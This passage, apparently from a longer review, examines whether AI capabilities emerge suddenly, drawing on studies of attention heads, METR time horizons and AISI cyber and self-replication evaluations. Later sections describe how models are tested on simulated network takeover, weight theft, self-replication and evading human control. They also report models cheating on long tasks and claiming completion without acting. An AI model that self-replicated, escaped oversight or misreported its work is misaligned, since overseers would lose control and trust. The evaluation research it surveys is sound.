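In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether sudden changes inside a model cause sudden changes in its abilities. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. The runs for each size differed in their seed, the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and the order of its data. Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. In one test, the prompt was a string of digits followed by the same string without its last digit, which the model had to supply.

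All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between models of the same size. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The same pattern appeared in three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

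The probability of the right token is a continuous metric, so Baherwani and colleagues count these jumps as evidence against the mirage argument. That is reasonable, but for most of training the checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart, which is too far to show how sharp each rise was. Early improvements at very low values are also hard to see in the raw probability, though its logarithm would show them.

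Their best evidence is an intervention on the attention heads:

1. They took the first checkpoint that got the prompt right and recorded which tokens each of its attention heads drew on.
2. They gave the same prompt to the checkpoint before it, which got the prompt wrong, and forced one head at a time to use the later checkpoint's pattern.
3. They chose the 16 heads for which this raised the probability of the right token most, and forced the patterns of several of them at once.

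With enough heads changed, the earlier checkpoint did almost as well as the later one. It must therefore already have had most of the other components the task required, and lacked mainly the right attention patterns. This is another case of one late component limiting performance. For the repeated string, the missing patterns belonged to at least two heads, one that attended to the previous token and one that copied.

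The result applies most directly to single prompts. Baherwani and colleagues found that a model learned to answer different prompts for the same task at different points in training, although the heads important for each prompt overlapped much more than expected by chance. A benchmark score averaged over hundreds of prompts could therefore rise gradually even if the model learned to answer each one suddenly.

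Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on an artificial task whose components they knew. The network receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three particular input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The output bits are separate components, each with its own loss. The total loss fell in steps, one each time the network abruptly learned an output bit. In the case they examined closely, two attention heads switched at that moment from spreading their attention evenly to focusing on the three relevant inputs. Networks with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders.

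The researchers then biased every head towards the correct inputs from the start. The long flat periods disappeared, and the networks learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately. The slow step had been finding the right inputs, which the networks then combined easily. Finding them became harder as the input grew longer. With 32 input bits instead of 16, the networks failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps in almost every version except those in which an output depended on just one input or on all of them.

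Each output bit in this experiment is a parity problem of the kind that Barak and colleagues studied. Their result suggests that slow changes in the weights came before each abrupt improvement, though Baherwani and colleagues didn't look for them. If that result holds here, the output bits improve suddenly and the total falls in steps, but each bit depends on weights that change gradually. Whether "the components" improve gradually then depends on the level at which a researcher measures them, and a tester is likely to stop at a level where the components have names.

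### One run and the average of many

Seeds also matter when researchers compare models of different sizes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on addition, using hundreds of random seeds. They trained the models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on adding 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, with few models in between.

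As models got bigger, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the average score and the share of models scoring above 20% rose much more gradually. Each model either learned a method that worked on longer numbers or didn't, and larger size mainly raised the chance that it would learn one.

Averaging training runs that each improve suddenly produces a smooth curve in the same way. Suppose 100 runs each jump from 0 to 100% in a single step, with the jumps spread evenly between steps 10,000 and 60,000. At step 35,000, half have jumped, so the average is 50%, though no run has ever scored 50%. The average at any moment is the share of runs that have jumped. Its slope depends on how widely the jumps are spread over time, so it can't be used to judge how sudden each one is.

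The reverse mistake is to infer a sharp threshold from one run at each size. If five sizes of model have success chances of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%, a researcher who trains one of each has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump, where every model up to some size fails and every larger one succeeds. In most of the remaining cases, a larger model would fail where a smaller one succeeded. Published comparisons such as GPT-3's usually have one run per size, so the size at which a score starts to rise sharply may partly depend on luck.

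To check that exact-match scoring hadn't created the two clusters, Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on each answer's worst token instead, and the results still had two peaks. They also found one real threshold. No single-layer model could handle the longer numbers, however wide it was. Successful models appeared abruptly at three layers, but most models of that size still failed. The smallest network that can learn a task may therefore be much smaller than the networks that usually learn it.

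Training large models from scratch 80 times would be too expensive, so for a more realistic test the researchers started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights in its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained it further with 80 seeds for each of several mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, the English-language exam. With 5% exam questions, most of the models scored near zero. With 10%, they split into a group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. A version with 1.5 billion parameters had no failures at the 10% mixture.

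The two groups differed mostly in whether a model answered with one of the options at all. Some models in the better group also recovered enough knowledge to beat guessing. So the component that appeared suddenly was a simple one, using the answer format, and failing at it hid whatever the other models knew. The two peaks remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy.

An average over seeds is of limited use to a developer who trains one large model. It can support an estimate that the next model has a 70% chance of acquiring an ability, but it can't show whether that model will acquire it. To say more, the developer needs a measurement from the run itself.

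### Forecasting from a precursor

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether the previous-token head could provide one. The paper is a single-author preprint on very small models, and nobody has independently confirmed its results. But Howe fixed many of the predictions before running the experiments and reports the ones that failed.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their seeds, on an artificial language in which sequences often repeat. The capability counted as present once repetition made the right token about seven times as probable in two consecutive tests, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In all 30 runs, an attention head's score for attending to the previous token passed a fixed threshold first, by a median of 975 steps. The order in which the runs passed the threshold almost exactly matched the order in which they gained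 the capability, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

The training loss predicted the order equally well. But its median warning was only 50 steps, even with the best threshold, which Howe chose with hindsight, so it was detecting a jump that had practically begun. Early, partial success at copying didn't predict the timing (the correlation was −0.03). In this experiment, measuring the mechanism gave better advance warning than either the total loss or partial credit for the capability.

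The forecasts were better than a guess, though less impressive than the correlation suggests. All 30 runs succeeded within 1,750 steps of one another, so always guessing the midpoint of that range would have been off by at most 875 steps. Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast window about 300 steps wide, and the other half all fell inside it. With the rule fixed in advance, all 10 new runs of a wider model fell inside the window, as did 9 of 10 runs in a new language.

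The fixed delay of 975 steps didn't hold under larger changes. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, made the delay 2.27 times as long. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the alarm went off at a median of 84% of the time the capability took to arrive, with a range of 74 to 90%. An alarm at step 5,000 would therefore predict arrival at around step 5,950. The rule also passed a test on five new runs, but Howe has no explanation for the 84%.

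The precursor also appeared first in public models. Howe examined five Pythia models and one model from each of two generations of OLMo, another openly available family. In the Pythia models, the previous-token score was already high after about 1 billion tokens of training, when the models could barely copy. By the next checkpoint, at 2 billion, they copied well. OLMo-2 had the precursor but not the capability at 1 billion tokens, but its next public checkpoint was at 21 billion. These results support the claim that the precursor comes first across three model families, but the checkpoints are too far apart to measure the delay or to show how suddenly the precursor formed.

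Howe then tried to make the alarm fail. In the first artificial language, a previous-token head is useful only for copying repeated sequences. Howe designed a second language in which the previous token also helps to predict the next one directly, and trained ten models on it that had no opportunity to learn copying. The alarm went off in all ten because the head had formed for this other use, but the capability never appeared. A rule that also required early signs of copying raised no false alarms in either language. In ten runs of the second language where copying could develop, the rule raised the alarm a median of 1,900 steps before the capability appeared and correctly predicted the order in which the runs developed it.

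Anyone who tracks components of dangerous capabilities could run into the same failure, because most of those components have ordinary uses. Models learn to write code and operate software because people want them to, so these skills are weak evidence that a model will soon be able to copy itself to other computers. Howe found a similar problem in a separate set of grokking experiments. Some networks had formed the right internal structure but couldn't generalise, and they seemed further along than networks that were about to succeed. On those runs, no alarm kept its false-alarm rate to 5%.

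None of these forecasts required the precursor to grow gradually. Howe's rule uses only the moment when the previous-token score passes a threshold. If the head had formed in a single step, that moment would have been easier to date, and the warning would have been just as long. The precursor only has to come well before the capability, with a consistent delay between them. A sudden precursor has the disadvantage that the warning starts only when it appears, whereas a gradual one could be noticed earlier.

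### How far the results reach

These studies used small models and examined elementary abilities. The largest model in which Baherwani and colleagues compared seeds has less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, and Howe ran all the experiments on one consumer graphics card. The evidence that such results apply to larger models is strongest for induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues saw the same early change in language models of every size they trained, except those with only one layer. There is no comparable evidence for the other mechanisms. Baherwani and colleagues say it's an open question whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

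Copying is also unusual in having a known precursor. Researchers found the previous-token head by studying the internals of small models, and nobody has done the same for abilities such as planning a cyberattack. Howe also calibrated the forecasts on dozens of runs and measured false alarms on models that couldn't learn to copy, but a frontier developer usually has only one run of its largest model and no version with the ability blocked. It could train blocked versions of smaller models, as Howe recommends, but it would have to assume that the delay scales up in a known way.

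The abilities people most want to forecast may depend on a single attention pattern that forms late in training or on thousands that form at different times. Experiments on copying also can't show which, so they can't show whether those abilities will appear suddenly or gradually.

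## Step reliability and the length of tasks

Researchers can use task length to test the component argument without knowing what the components are. Longer tasks usually have more steps, so if AI agents fail long tasks only because they have more chances to make a mistake, the agents' success rate should fall predictably with length.

### A constant failure rate

Most of the data come from METR, a research non-profit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 170 tasks, mainly in software and research. They measured the length of each task by how long skilled people took to do it, then fitted a curve for each agent to success rate against task length. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which its curve predicts a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*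 explains, agents usually finish several times faster than people, so the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a very simple model of these results. Suppose that an agent has the same small chance λ of failing in each minute of work, measured in human time, and that any failure ends the attempt. Its chance of completing a task of t minutes is then

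S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h), where h = (ln 2)/λ

This is the product rule with very short steps. Each extra h minutes of task length halves the success rate, so h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the half-life, as h × ln p / ln 0.5:

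| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 0.152 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 52 seconds |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's exponential model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which he considered close enough, given the noise. He also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. They fitted about as well as METR's curves, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. But he compared them by eye, and called for a formal test.

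If the failure rate is constant, that is indirect evidence for the first premise of the component argument, because it suggests that the tasks consist of many steps, that an agent must complete all of them, and that it rarely recovers from a mistake. People's success fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would predict about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but they still completed more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their errors, or the figures may mix stronger and weaker performers.

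### Long tasks made of one easy step

METR's longer tasks may require different skills as well as more steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, avoided this complication by building long tasks from a single repeated step. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the model was given all the knowledge it needed (the dictionary) and the plan (which words to look up), any failure had to come from execution.

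The first experiments used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, although their first-step scores were nearly the same.

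If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the longest task that a model completes with probability s has about

H = ln s / ln p

steps. At s = 50%, this gives 69 steps for a step accuracy of 99% and 693 for 99.9%. Step accuracies of 91.7%, 95.8%, 97.9% and 98.9% correspond to 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. Each doubling in length therefore needs a smaller gain in step accuracy than the last, so the length of tasks can grow exponentially while scores on short tasks seem to level off.

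Sinha and colleagues also tested leading models of 2025 by giving them many words at once and letting them reason before answering. The table shows the largest number of words for which each model got the total right at least 80% of the time. The last column works backwards from that number to an error rate, on the assumption that all steps are equally reliable and independent:

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied errors |
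|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

All four would score between 99.8% and 100% on a test of single steps, but one could handle a task 18 times as long as another could.

### How earlier errors affect later steps

In the turn-by-turn experiments, a step counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell as the task went on. The decline might have come from the growing length of the text or from the model's own mistakes. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

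Both causes mattered. With a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, but this effect shrank with model size and almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Errors in the record lowered accuracy further, and the drop grew with the share of errors. Increasing model size didn't eliminate this second effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a record full of errors with more errors.

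Self-conditioning makes a model's chance of getting a step right depend on whether it got earlier ones wrong, so steps aren't independent and errors cluster in the same attempts. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right until its first error and 80% afterwards. Its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99^50, or 61%. But if a tester averaged the accuracy at each step over all attempts and multiplied the 50 averages, they would predict about 8%. This is too low because the averages include attempts that had already failed. The correct calculation multiplies each step's success rate among attempts with no earlier errors.

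How well a model performs after an error matters a great deal if errors can be repaired, but not if a single error ruins the task. A mistake left in the record can make further mistakes more likely just when the agent needs to recover. This effect, called self-conditioning, did not appear in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing the earlier turns reduced it in models that didn't reason. The effect therefore depends on the model and set-up, though Sinha and colleagues also found it in more realistic agent tests, including one that simulates shopping on a website.

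### Why the 50% and 80% horizons are so far apart

If the failure rate were constant, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six. On the same original suite, METR later estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of 10.7. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes.

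Tasks of unequal difficulty could produce such a gap. Suppose that the agent's half-life is 18 hours on 60% of tasks, whatever their length, and 30 minutes on the other 40%. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is then 4 hours 46 minutes and its 80% horizon is 28 minutes. These are almost exactly the published figures, even though the failure rate is constant within each task. The difficult tasks bring overall success below 80% at short lengths, and the easy ones keep it near 50% for hours.

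Correlated steps could have the same effect. If an agent misreads the instructions in 16% of its attempts and gets everything wrong as a result, and otherwise fails at a constant rate, the ratio is 10.6. But if misreadings happened at random, repeated attempts at the same task would often have different results. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six results would agree on only about 3% of tasks. This points to differences between tasks, including whether an agent consistently misreads them.

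The form of the fitted curve is a less likely cause. METR assumes that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. Fitting that curve to a large amount of data with a constant failure rate always gives a ratio below 4. But the ratio for a single model depends entirely on how steep its curve is, which is hard to measure with few long tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compares METR's method with one that gives every model the same steepness, and therefore the same ratio. The method with shared steepness predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. Much of the difference in ratio between Opus 4.5 and other models may therefore be noise, though the usual ratio of four to six still needs an explanation.

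Ord has since abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted curves that allow the rate to change during a task and found that every model's curve implied a falling rate. For a typical model, Hamilton's figures give a ratio of 6.6. Ord had expected Opus 4.5's curve to look more like the human curve, which declines even more slowly, and was puzzled that it resembled other models' curves. He also warns that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

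But the apparent fall may come from mixing tasks, as Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that whenever METR's curve gives a ratio of 4 or more, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can reproduce it exactly. So can tasks on which the failure rate rises.

Repeated attempts can help to separate these possibilities. If an agent fails at a constant rate λ on a task of length t, its chance of succeeding on two attempts in a row is e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt), the same as its chance of succeeding on one attempt at a task twice as long. Two successes in a row on the same one-hour task should then be as common as one success on a two-hour task, even if λ varies between tasks, provided it varies in the same way at both lengths. If the failure rate falls during a task, the longer task with the same success rate will be more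 than two hours long, and if the failure rate rises, it will be less than two hours long.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any model. For the five strongest models on the original suite, including Opus 4.5, the matching tasks were typically only about 1.3 times as long. Errors may accumulate during a task, as they do in self-conditioning, or the difficulty of tasks for agents may rise faster than the time people need to do them. The evidence is weaker on METR's newer suite, where the result disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its assumptions can't be verified with METR's data. Zhao recommends testing agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

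### A steady trend made of tasks that flip

METR's chart of time horizons against release date shows steady exponential growth. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the 50% horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR later estimated a doubling time of 129 days for the period since 2023, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source.

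If the time horizon doubles every four months, success on tasks of a fixed length should rise gradually. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, going from 10% to 90% success requires that rate to fall 22-fold, which takes about 18 months. METR's fitted curves are flatter. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, the same rise takes nearly two and a half years.

Those figures are averages over many tasks, and any one task can change much faster. Suppose that each task flips from never solved to always solved when models reach a certain level of ability, and that this level varies between tasks of the same length. With the same ratio of five, doubling the horizon raises success on tasks as long as the new horizon from 36% to 50%, so about one in seven of those tasks flips. The trend would be smooth because different tasks flip at different times, just as the loss in the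 quantization model falls smoothly while individual skills are learned suddenly.

GPT-5's results partly fit this picture, since it either always or never solved two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. It solved the remaining third only some of the time, so some tasks do pass through a stage of unreliable success, but one model's results can't show how long that stage lasts. However long it lasts, someone who extends METR's trend can estimate what share of eight-hour tasks next year's models will complete, but not which ones.

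### The latest horizons

METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's 50% horizon at about 4 minutes, and Metavert puts Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, after METR corrected an error in March 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and put a notice on its chart that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite".

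The horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, few or no tasks are near that length, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Cheating also makes long tasks harder to score. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

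The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026, on LessWrong) recalculated the chart to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

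On 20 November 2026, METR published the assessment *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

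### What length leaves out

The time a task takes a human is only a rough measure of its number of steps, and difficulty for an agent doesn't rise evenly with that time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of METR's tasks was for AI systems and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

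The steps must also depend on one another for length to matter. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them separately. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

A task's length doesn't show which skills its steps require. Two tasks in METR's suite may both take two hours but need quite different skills, whereas every step in Sinha and colleagues' experiment is the same, so one error rate describes the whole task. Kwa and colleagues read through failed attempts and saw that newer agents were better at using tools and adapting to mistakes, but still struggled where they had to seek out information or got no clear feedback. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The writer Ramez Naam argues in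 *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of research task that models can complete inside OpenAI, where the work is messier.

An agent may fail even a five-minute task every time if it lacks a skill the task needs. Its time horizon can still keep doubling if enough of the other tasks don't need that skill.

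## AI agents scored by steps and by component skills

A time horizon combines results from many tasks, so it can't show where in a task an agent went wrong or which skill it lacked. Testers can find out by counting the steps an agent completes in one long task, or by separately testing each skill the task requires.

### A simulated network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that the whole attack would take a person about 20 hours, and METR's time horizons become unreliable beyond 16 hours.

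The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, compares several models on this attack. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview each made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished three times. It was the first model to finish the attack. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, adds a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished three of ten.

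Opus 4.6 couldn't finish the task within the limit, but its step count showed that it typically got halfway, which the completion rate didn't capture. A model has to get through the earlier stages before it can take over the network, so progress on the steps necessarily comes before completion. The count's value as advance warning depends on whether it also indicates how close a model is to finishing.

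Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or 220 steps in total. Its three complete attempts account for 96 of those, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the gap between the two models' averages therefore comes from the three complete attempts.

### Signs of a bottleneck

The institute doesn't publish an estimate of how the 32 steps differ in difficulty, but one can compare its results with what equally hard steps would produce. Suppose that every step has the same success rate s, and that an attempt ends at the first failure. The chance of completing at least k steps is s^k, so the average number completed is

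s + s² + … + s³² = s(1 − s³²) / (1 − s)

For this to equal 16, s must be about 95.3%, so Opus 4.6 should finish about 22% of its attempts. The chance of no completions in ten attempts is then 0.78^10, or about 9%. For Mythos Preview, an average of 22 implies a step success rate of 97.6% and a completion rate of 46%. Three or fewer completions would happen about a quarter of the time.

Neither result is surprising alone. If the steps were equally hard, the two models together would be expected to finish about seven of their 20 attempts, but they finished three. A shortfall that large would have about a 5% chance. This hints at a bottleneck, since one or two very hard steps could stop most attempts late in the task, leaving the average number of steps completed high but few attempts finished. In the extreme case, Opus 4.6 would complete the first 16 steps and fail the 17th on every attempt.

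But under the same assumptions, an average over only ten attempts has a standard error of about 3.6 steps. If Opus 4.6's true average were 12.5 steps, it would complete 11% of attempts and have a 31% chance of completing none in ten. The completion counts are just as uncertain. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and completed three between them, all three completions would come from the same model 21% of the time. Even the improvement from three completions to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance.

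The token limit is a more serious problem, because an agent can retry a failed step until it runs out of tokens. The institute found that models were still making progress as they approached the limit. If Opus 4.6 worked at a steady pace and ran out of tokens at around step 16, it would never finish, even if all the steps were equally hard. A larger budget alone would fix this. Counting how many attempts stopped at each step under different budgets would help distinguish a slow agent from one that is stuck.

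### Hacking skills tested in isolation

The AI Security Institute also tests separate skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to find a hidden piece of text. It reports that no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

The component skills came before the whole attack, but they rose quickly, from nothing to 73% in about a year, and the first complete attack came within that same year. Earlier, slower progress may have gone undetected, because each challenge is itself an all-or-nothing test that can take many steps.

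Progress looks smoother when measured by task length. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of isolated cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above that trend, and the institute says it is unclear whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

By May, the isolated tests were too easy to be much use. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. GPT-5.5 finished the full attack only 30% of the time, and the newer Mythos Preview 60%. If the 32 steps were equally hard, those completion rates would correspond to step success rates of 96.3% and 98.4%, a difference too small to detect with six tasks. The isolated tests were most informative while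 scores on them were low, and could measure little further improvement by the time completion of the full attack was improving fastest.

Completing the test attack is also only one component of what a real attacker would need to do. The model starts with access to an undefended network, and actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty.

### The components of autonomous replication

The institute's *RepliBench* tests the components of self-replication without testing the whole. It works backwards from an AI system that copies itself across the internet, using a version of fault tree analysis, an engineering method for breaking an event down into the conditions that would produce it. The result is four capabilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to those computers while evading human control. *RepliBench*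 divides these into 20 families of tasks. The number of individual tasks is probably 86, the figure in the paper's abstract and in a caption in the institute's summary, although the summary's text gives 65.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when the researchers used only the hardest version of each. These scores are pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This measure is lenient, because a model that succeeds on one attempt in 15 scores about 50%. If replication required four such tasks in a row, the model would manage it about once in 50,000 tries with one attempt at each task, and about once in 16 with ten attempts at each. The same component scores can therefore mean very different chances of replication, depending on whether the agent can retry after a failure. It can probably retry a software installation, but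 a failed attempt to steal its own weights might alert the developer.

*RepliBench* aims to provide evidence that models *can't* replicate, so a lenient measure suits it. If a model fails a necessary component even with ten attempts, it very likely can't replicate. The researchers explicitly don't claim that a model which passes every component could replicate. Nobody has shown that the list of components is complete, or that a model could carry them out one after another.

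Even concluding that a model can't do a whole task because it failed one component requires two assumptions. The first is that the task requires that component. All the models failed a test that required them to fabricate a selfie and a matching identity document to open a financial account, but an agent with a human accomplice wouldn't need to pass it. The second is that the models were trying. The researchers saw models claim to have completed a task without taking any action, refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip parts that seemed unethical. A component score that is low for this reason could rise as soon as the model became more willing, without any new skill.

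The identity test also shows how a bottleneck can disappear suddenly. The researchers expected scores on it to improve substantially because developers had released better image generators since the tests. An agent could gain this component skill from a tool someone else built, so the trend in its own earlier scores would poorly predict when it would gain the skill.

### How the whole can look easier than its parts

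A task can't be easier than its hardest necessary part, so it is puzzling that Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, reported that 11 of 32 AI systems fully replicated themselves. Out of ten attempts each, the two best systems succeeded in seven, and one with a 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in three. All of them used openly available models, which Pan and colleagues describe as ranking well below the leading models of the time.

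The explanation is mostly that the two studies set tasks of very different difficulty:

| Capability | *RepliBench* | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the weights | Extract them from a server, past security measures of varying strength | Copy them from a folder the agent can already read |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, raise money, pass an identity check | Request a computer with a password supplied in the instructions |
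| Installing a copy | Spread across several machines, with each copy able to do the same | Start one copy, using deployment scripts supplied with the agent |
| Persistence | Build lasting control over a network of machines | The copy must answer a greeting |

Pan and colleagues gave the systems no step-by-step procedure and left some required software off the installation list, so the systems had to discover what was missing and recover from errors. But a system could still complete their version of the whole task while failing the harder versions of every part in *RepliBench*.

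Suppose that replication has four independent parts, each with an easy and a hard version, and that a model succeeds at each easy part 95% of the time and each hard part 40% of the time. It then completes the full easy task 81% of the time and the full hard task less than 3% of the time. Anyone who compares the full easy task with the hard parts will see 81% against 40%, and may wrongly conclude that the parts aren't really necessary or that the component tests are faulty. Conversely, if testers make the components simpler than in the real task, a model can pass all of them and fail the full task, which looks like an inability to combine skills.

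Pan and colleagues have a different explanation for why their results are more alarming than those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own models on parts of replication. They think the companies failed to bring out what their models could do. The agent program that Pan and colleagues used has the model list what it still lacks and plan three steps ahead before each action. This may well have helped, but they didn't run the program on the harder tasks, so its effect is unknown.

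Pan and colleagues also describe self-replication as emerging once a model passes a threshold of general ability, because no system succeeded if its model averaged below about 39 on LiveBench, a broad benchmark. Ten attempts per system are too few to establish such a threshold, since a system with a 5% chance of success has a 60% chance of failing all ten. They also counted the milestones each system reached, such as transferring the files or starting the copied model, and the count generally rose with the LiveBench score. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters reached 32% more milestones than the previous version of the same size.

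*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered enough of it, and would apply outside the laboratory. They rated both *RepliBench* and the Pan study reasonable on the first question and doubtful on the other two. The review therefore counts *RepliBench* as weak evidence against autonomous replication and the Pan study as weak evidence for it. Under the review's rules, this conflict makes the property "speculative".

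Both results can be true, although that label suggests that at least one study is wrong. Models of early 2025 could copy themselves when the obstacles were small, but couldn't reliably overcome several of the obstacles they would meet in reality. Uuk and colleagues come close to this view when they call the studies complementary, with one testing breadth and the other depth. The dispute is also partly about what counts as the full process. Uuk and colleagues don't accept that Pan and colleagues demonstrated it, because nobody has shown an AI system acquiring resources, evading detection and sustaining itself in realistic conditions.

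The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so its ratings provide little information about later ones. It also does not combine its eight properties into an overall estimate of the risk. Existing accounts of how humans might lose control treat the properties as necessary contributors, but there is no validated model of how they combine and no evidence that all of them together would be enough to cause loss of control. *RepliBench* likewise acknowledges that a model could pass every component and still be unable to replicate.

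### Failing before the skill is needed

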